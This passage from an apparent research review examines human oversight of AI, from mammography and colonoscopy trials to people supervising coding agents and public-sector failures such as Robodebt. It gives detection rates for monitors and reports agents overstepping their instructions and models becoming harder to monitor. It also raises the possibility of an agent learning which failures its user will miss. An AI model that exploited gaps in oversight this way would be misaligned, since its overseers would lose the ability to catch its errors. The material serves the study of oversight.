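| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

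ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers, and it did.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how many of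 the extra cancers were worth finding early.

### A redesigned job, not an added reviewer

The trial tested a whole way of working. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, describes it as redefining how radiologists' work is organised rather than replacing them.

Several features of the job probably helped. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and nobody with less than two years could read scans alone. They formed a view before seeing the marks. They were also free to disagree with the system in practice. Although they were instructed to recall extra-high-risk women, they recalled only 38.9% of them. When they did recall a woman, further tests showed whether she had cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from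 this feedback when to trust the system, which could explain why the gain in cancers found grew from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full trial, though chance could also explain the increase.

A benefits office that has a caseworker approve its software's refusals copies almost none of the Swedish trial's features. The caseworker sees the recommendation before he reads the file, and usually nobody tells him later whether he was right. The Swedish result is therefore no evidence that his review protects claimants. The trial also does not show which features an office would need to copy, because the researchers introduced them all together.

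The trial also had no group in which AI decided alone, so it could not directly measure how much the radiologists improved on the system. In the first analysis, recalling every woman who scored 10 would have meant recalling 2,875 women and catching 208 of the 244 cancers found. The radiologists recalled 861 women and found all 244. This comparison favours the radiologists because it leaves out any cancers that they missed and the rule would have caught, but it still suggests that they removed many false alarms.

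Other trials have used AI in screening in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two of them. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. In a Korean programme where a single radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

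MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and a single unit in Malmö read all the scans. ecancer quotes Jessie Gommers, first author of the paper on the final results, as saying that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

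*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies performed without it. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before several centres introduced the technology with 648 done without it afterwards, and covered 19 doctors. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

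A simple calculation from these figures gives a range of about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the calculation treats the examinations as independent, which they may not be, because 19 doctors performed all of them.

The larger problem is that the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes at the same time could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more tired or had less time. New equipment also tends to change how a clinic works in other ways, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

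AI could plausibly cause such a fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's box may search less actively when working without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

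| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

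The Norwegian trial does not refute the earlier study. In the earlier study, doctors were still using AI for some patients when their work without it was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which are easier to overlook.

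Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years and found no decline in how well they worked without AI. Over such a long period, though, ordinary practice may have improved their skills enough to hide any harm from AI.

The Swedish mammography trial provides indirect evidence on whether working with AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. The same radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If their skill had declined, cancer detection in the group without AI should have dropped, but it stayed at 5.0 per 1,000, about the usual rate for the programme. Whether AI use erodes skill may therefore depend on the task and on how people use the system. The Swedish radiologists had to read each scan before turning on the AI's marks, while a doctor performing a colonoscopy sees the AI's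 boxes as they appear.

The colonoscopy findings matter most for oversight where a person is expected to take over when the AI fails. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, which is a form of Bainbridge's irony. If the fall in unaided performance that Budzyń and colleagues reported was real, it occurred in doctors who were still doing many examinations without AI, so mixing assisted and unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. It would also mean that people perform worst soon after an unexpected failure, before they readjust. A benefits office that relies on its caseworkers during an outage would need to measure how well they assess claims without the software, before introducing it and regularly afterwards.

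### Call screeners and the faulty risk scores

Evidence from public services is more limited, and the most informative case is now historical. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help call screeners on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool used government records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, it displayed a "mandatory" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

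The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports on which screeners had been free to decide.

The screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterwards. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory according to the recalculated scores, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

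The screeners also compensated for many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the rest, which indicates that the screeners had noticed real differences between the families.

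Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that appeared by mistake and 34% of all mandatory labels, so they were somewhat more likely to override a mistaken label than a correct one. These figures only approximate detection and false override rates, because De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family. A screener may also have had a good reason to investigate despite a low risk score, such as something the caller said.

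De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions made the corrections possible. Screeners heard the call and could open the original records, which often contained the information the tool had misread. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a score. If it had also listed its inputs as an explanation, screeners might have noticed the fault, but they might also have decided that they didn't need to look at the records.

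The first condition is probably the most important for other systems. The screeners' evidence did not depend on the faulty calculation, so when the score was wrong, they still had a correct source to check it against. For the housing caseworker, that source would be the payslips.

Even so, screeners corrected individual cases without identifying the underlying fault. In the terms used by Gaube and colleagues, real-time oversight partly worked, but systemic oversight came late. The study also cannot show how screeners hired after 2016, who never did the job without a score, would have coped.

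De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise field studies of courts, which are less encouraging. In Kentucky, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the researchers found no sign that screeners' use of the tool widened racial gaps. All these studies concern simple scoring tools, and comparable field evidence on newer AI in welfare, courts or hiring is scarce.

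### What each stage of clinical testing shows about people

Medical researchers increasingly test AI in stages, much as they test drugs. Each stage can reveal something about the users that the previous stage could not.

| Stage | What researchers do | What they newly learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Offline testing | Run the model on past cases | Nothing yet, because nobody uses the output |
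| Small live evaluation | Observe a few clinicians using it with patients | Whether they understand it, when and why they disagree with it, and how quickly they learn |
| Randomised trial | Compare the new way of working with the old one | Whether people using the system achieve better outcomes |
| Monitoring | Track results in routine use | Whether reliance and skill change over time, and how less experienced staff manage |

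Offline tests can predict a model's behaviour well. In earlier studies on past scans, the system used in Sweden gave its top score to 87–90% of cancers found at screening, compared with 85% in the trial's first analysis. But the researchers also feared that radiologists reading alone would become anxious and refer more scans to consensus meetings, which offline tests could not measure. In the trial, radiologists referred 3.8% of scans with AI and 3.7% without it.

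The second stage is the easiest to skip. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022, says researchers should report from this stage, among other things, who the users were and what training they had, how the system changed their work, how often and why they departed from its recommendations, what errors occurred, and how usable they found it. A small study can reveal, for example, that clinicians misread a score or switch off an alert, while the design is still easy to change, but it is usually too small to show whether patients do better. As a reporting guideline, DECIDE-AI does not set a pass mark or require anyone to run the study.

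A randomised trial exposes many more people to the system, so it needs a safety limit. The Swedish team planned its first analysis as a safety check and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only three cancers per 1,000 women, but it found 6.1.

Monitoring is necessary because a successful trial can change how people behave. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI. Benefits may also shrink outside trials. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that AI has improved adenoma detection less in routine practice than in trials.

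Software updates raise a further difficulty. The Swedish researchers are storing the trial's mammograms to test new versions of the AI on them. These tests will show how an updated model scores old scans, but not how radiologists will respond to its new scores and marks. A provider that repeats only the offline test after an update has therefore completed only the first stage of evaluation for the new version.

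### Where field and laboratory results differ

In the Swedish trial, as in the pooled laboratory experiments, AI helped people. The trial did not include AI alone, so it could not test the experiments' other finding, that people with AI do worse on average than whichever of the two does better alone. ScreenTrustCAD did include AI alone, and one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than AI by itself. This is some evidence that skilled people can improve on a strong system's results in practice, although the difference was small and a full comparison would also have to count false alarms.

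The Allegheny screeners corrected many of their tool's mistakes, while the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose no better with AI than without it. This may be partly because the screeners had a phone call and the original records, whereas the recruiters and bankers saw only what the AI could use. A laboratory test that removes such information may underestimate good overseers, but it may also overestimate overseers whose office gives them only the software's summary.

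Researchers in field studies often do not know which decisions were right. Social workers visited only the families that screeners chose to investigate, so nobody knows how many at-risk children the screeners missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately showing staff wrong scores in a randomised field trial would be unethical, so they had to rely on scores that were wrong by accident.

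## Studies of people supervising AI agents

In the trials and field studies, people judged one output at a time, such as a scan or a risk score, but someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a sequence of actions. Suppose the benefits office replaced its software with an agent. To process one claim, the agent might look up the claimant's wages, email her employer about an unusual payment, correct her file, write the decision letter and schedule the first transfer, all within a few minutes.

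A recommendation has no effect until the caseworker accepts it, but he cannot unsend an email that an agent has sent to an employer, and a mistake in an early step can carry through to the letter. The record of the agent's commands, documents and written reasoning may be far too long to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is usually also its overseer. The caseworker who wants the claim finished must also decide whether each step is safe.

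Nearly all the evidence comes from software development, where people use agents most. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version, so supervising agents may be harder in other settings, such as a benefits office.

### Approval prompts

Many agents request permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. This let users check every step, but it required a great many approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of prompts at the time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

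A high approval rate for commands proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may do so because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read the plans.

Many users also set up the agent to show them fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, often one broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

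To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded error, and approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

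| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for the automated check. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the rate only to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of this drop, although the testers who got through that many prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Fatigue cannot explain why five in six testers missed the command even at the start, so breaks alone would not prevent most of the misses.

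These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and used them to justify changing its default. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so they had little to lose. Each saw one dangerous command, and the published results omit how often they refused harmless ones. Developers protecting their own systems might do better, but they would have to do several times better to match the automated check.

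### From approving each step to stepping in

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

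Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users no longer approving each step (being in the loop) but intervening when something goes wrong (being on the loop). The figures fit that account, but they do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or before any damage was done. People who reach 750 sessions are also enthusiasts, who may have trusted the agent more from the start.

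### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Much of the oversight the developers described happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately.

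Few participants watched the agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the discussion concerned review after the agent had finished. Developers found this slow because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. If they asked for a correction, they had to read everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. One still approved every line. Others relied on four shortcuts:

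- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did, although agents can depart from their plans.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and sometimes the agent had written them.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to check it. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

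Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That describes the workload fairly, but each shortcut leaves a predictable gap where an evaluator can plant errors. For example, the evaluator could give developers a sound plan and code that departs from it.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The study also relies on self-reports, which proved unreliable in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

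*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted this only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best long-term evidence comes from company records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

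In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers reached it in ten months. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

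| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviews with comments accounted for almost all of the decline. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. With twice the load, reviewers probably had less time to read each pull request carefully, though they may have read some carefully and approved them without comment.

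Reviewers did not scrutinise AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled ones received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The company handled the volume of code by sending more of it through automated review, whether a person or an AI had written it.

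Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious errors. Alternatively, the errors may still be there, since a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

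The records come from a single company with generous AI budgets, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. They still show how an organisation can keep human review as a normal part of its process while people examine much less of the work. The company measured success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not reflect this drop in scrutiny.

### Oversight inside AI development

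Companies that develop AI now delegate part of that work to agents, so their own staff face the same problem of supervising them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of the company's coding agent among its researchers was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

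OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how far this delegation has gone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

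People still contribute a great deal. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But it is easier to intervene to get a task finished than to prevent harm. A researcher will usually notice that an experiment has crashed, but may mistake a flawed safety test for a success if its result is reassuring.

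OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the European expert group's terms, this keeps people in command. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce. In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving agents.

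Agents increasingly produce the code, experiments and analysis that people rely on to make decisions about AI systems. A manager deciding whether to release a model, for example, may rely on an evaluation that an agent wrote, ran and summarised. Usage figures and success rates do not measure how closely anyone checked the evaluation.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, a rate that barely changed over the study period. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. These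 contributors already had less review than others in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, when their rate was only about 50%. The most consequential code at AI companies is private, and reviewers there may be more or less careful than those in the open-source projects.

### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge's ironies of automation to argue that current AI agents are hard to supervise and also make people worse at supervising.

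Agents show users long reasoning traces and streams of approval requests instead of the information they need to make a decision. Passi argued in earlier work that this makes the current approach to transparency in agents incompatible with effective oversight. Users respond by approving quickly and relying on shortcuts. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what the agent is doing and lose the expertise to recognise a mistake.

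The third step is a feedback loop, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve anything that sounds fluent, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make later oversight even weaker. An agent might also learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice.

The evidence is weaker for each successive step. Anthropic's experiment and the developer interviews support the claim about quick approvals. There is little direct evidence that people lose skill by supervising agents, and the findings of the colonoscopy study of doctors working without AI have other possible explanations. The decline within a session in Anthropic's experiment could be ordinary tiredness that passes overnight. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". Developers could test for it by comparing the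 approval rates of successive models with the results of independent checks on the same actions.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They write that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference shows that adapting to agents will be harder, but not that people will fail to do it. Experienced users already supervise agents differently from new users, but nobody has yet measured whether they catch more errors.

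### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for developers, who decide what users see and when, and for deployers, who decide how people work. The paper reports no tests of these proposals. The table lists the main proposals with the most closely related evidence.

| Proposal | Mainly for | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Developers | Experiments on ordinary AI advice |
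| Agents act freely within limits and submit related actions for review as a batch | Developers | Users reject far more plans than single commands; no measure of errors caught |
| Automated checks come before human review | Developers | Anthropic's direct tests |
| Planted errors, or "canaries", show whether users are still checking | Both | Anthropic's experiment used one to measure detection |
| The system tracks review times and overrides | Both | Company records can reveal thinner review; no test of acting on them |
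| Staff regularly do the task without AI and train in spotting errors | Deployers | Studies of skill loss, which did not test this remedy |
| Staff take breaks, rotate and share long tasks | Deployers | Detection fell during sessions; no comparison with and without breaks |
| Overseers do not benefit from approving, and have no output targets | Deployers | Review thinned at a company with an output target; no comparison group |

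Of these remedies, only automated checks have been tested directly with agents. Planted errors have proved useful for measurement, but using a missed one to trigger a break or retraining remains a proposal. Another proposal is to have users commit to a view first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance. An agent's user would find this hard, because forming an independent view of a 200-step task could mean doing the task.

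The paper also introduces two proposals that have no track record. One is to monitor whether users look for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remedies have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Tracking how long people spend on reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know that a manager counts their overrides may simply override more often.

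### Fewer approvals and automated first review

Others argue that people should stop approving hundreds of small steps because they are poor at it. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In this mode, reading files and editing those inside the project need no approval. A separate AI model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

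In tests Anthropic reported before the change, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use.

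Whether those rates are good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the check would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and also block about 400 harmless ones. It would cause more errors than it prevents, but a false block usually just means the agent has to try again, while a missed command might delete a company's customer records.

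Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Automated review would let designers reserve human attention for a few important decisions, as most respondents to the *Hedwig* survey wanted. In the benefits office, an agent could look up records freely, an automated check could screen its emails, and the caseworker could decide whether to refuse a claim before any refusal letter went out.

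This arrangement also has drawbacks. The caseworker would see a finished case and might take the agent's summary as an accurate account of how the agent handled it, which is the first of the developers' shortcuts. Caseworkers would also get less practice, yet they would have to handle the cases the automated system could not resolve. Nobody has shown that people catch more errors when they see fewer prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the hardest approvals remain with users.

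Automated checks may also become less dependable as agents improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A check that caught 89% of dangerous commands from one generation of agents therefore needs testing again on the next generation, along with the people who rely on it.

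## What inquiries, audits and surveys found

Experiments and field studies usually start with a reviewer who already has a system's output in front of them. Official inquiries go further back, to who approved the system, what they knew, and who should have noticed when it went wrong. In each of the four cases in the table, an important check was missing or empty before any frontline reviewer could act.

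| Case | What the system was | Who was meant to be watching | Earliest missing or empty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules and arithmetic, with no machine learning | Department officials and lawyers, and outside watchdogs | Purpose and requirements: whether the method was lawful |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A self-learning risk model, alongside fraud investigations run by people | Officials who reviewed high-risk applications | Data and model development: nationality as a risk factor |
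| Uber test vehicle, Arizona | An automated driving system still in development | One operator in the car, and her managers | Testing before release: what would happen if the operator looked away |
| Anthropic's security tests | AI agents built on large language models | Anthropic and an outside testing company | Testing before release: whether the test was sealed off |

### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt reclaimed money from people who had received welfare payments. According to an article in The Conversation, it compared old benefit records with tax returns and automatically calculated "overpayments" from the discrepancies, with less human investigation than before.

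The calculation, known as income averaging, spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so her benefits look like overpayments. The same kind of mistake affects the housing claimant whose back pay counted as monthly income.

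Before Robodebt, staff investigated discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove a debt, often with payslips several years old.

The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The scheme began in 2015 and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The statement also accuses ministers of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. It came from the party that had replaced those ministers in office, but the public inquiry was similarly harsh about the institutions. According to the Australian Government response, the inquiry found serious failings in the public service and in the checks that should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

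The earliest of those checks came at the purpose and requirements stage, when government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. That is convincing only if the human would have been free to depart from the method. A caseworker instructed to apply averaging would have produced the same unlawful debts, but more slowly. One who could ask for payslips and reject the averaged figure might have prevented many of them.

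The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. One is that the welfare agency should design its policies and processes mainly around the people they are meant to serve, which is close to the definition of human-centred design. The commission also called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. According to Information Age, it also proposed a public body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability, and the publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The government counted 56 recommendations and accepted all of them in full or in principle.

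### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

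These officials were in the loop, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. An official who knows only that a file is "high risk" has a reason to search it for faults but cannot judge whether the suspicion is justified. Officials also could not see from single files that the model selected foreign nationals more often, so noticing this was a task for systemic oversight.

People caused much of the harm without using the model. Fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies. The tax authority also made parents repay a full year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or failure to pay part of their own contribution. This left many families owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019.

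A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), therefore criticised ministers, parliament and judges as well as tax officials, and called on every branch of the state to consider how to prevent it happening again. The government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Amnesty's recommendations were more specific about the technology. It called for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in this kind of risk scoring, and for a compulsory human rights assessment before an agency uses such a system.

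The usual remedy for a bad automated decision is an appeal to a person. Dutch parents could appeal, but for years their appeals failed because the judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. A benefits agency that counts appeals as a safeguard needs to know whether the people who hear them can depart from the policy behind the decision.

### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the road and the system, and to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

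The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not work out what she was or where she was going. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving. These were design choices, not mistakes learned from data, and they left the operator as the last protection in an emergency.

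She was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer left only 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour (about 17 metres per second).

The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also named contributing failures at Uber, first among them inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks. Transport Topics also lists ineffective oversight of the vehicle operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, so hardly anyone checked whether she was able to do the job, which was long, repetitive and usually uneventful.

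The NTSB made six recommendations, to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators, and Uber. ISHN reports that it wanted the federal regulator to require a safety plan from any company before the company tests such a system on public roads, and to check that the plan contains suitable safeguards. A reviewer could then ask, before testing begins, what happens if a bored operator picks up a phone.

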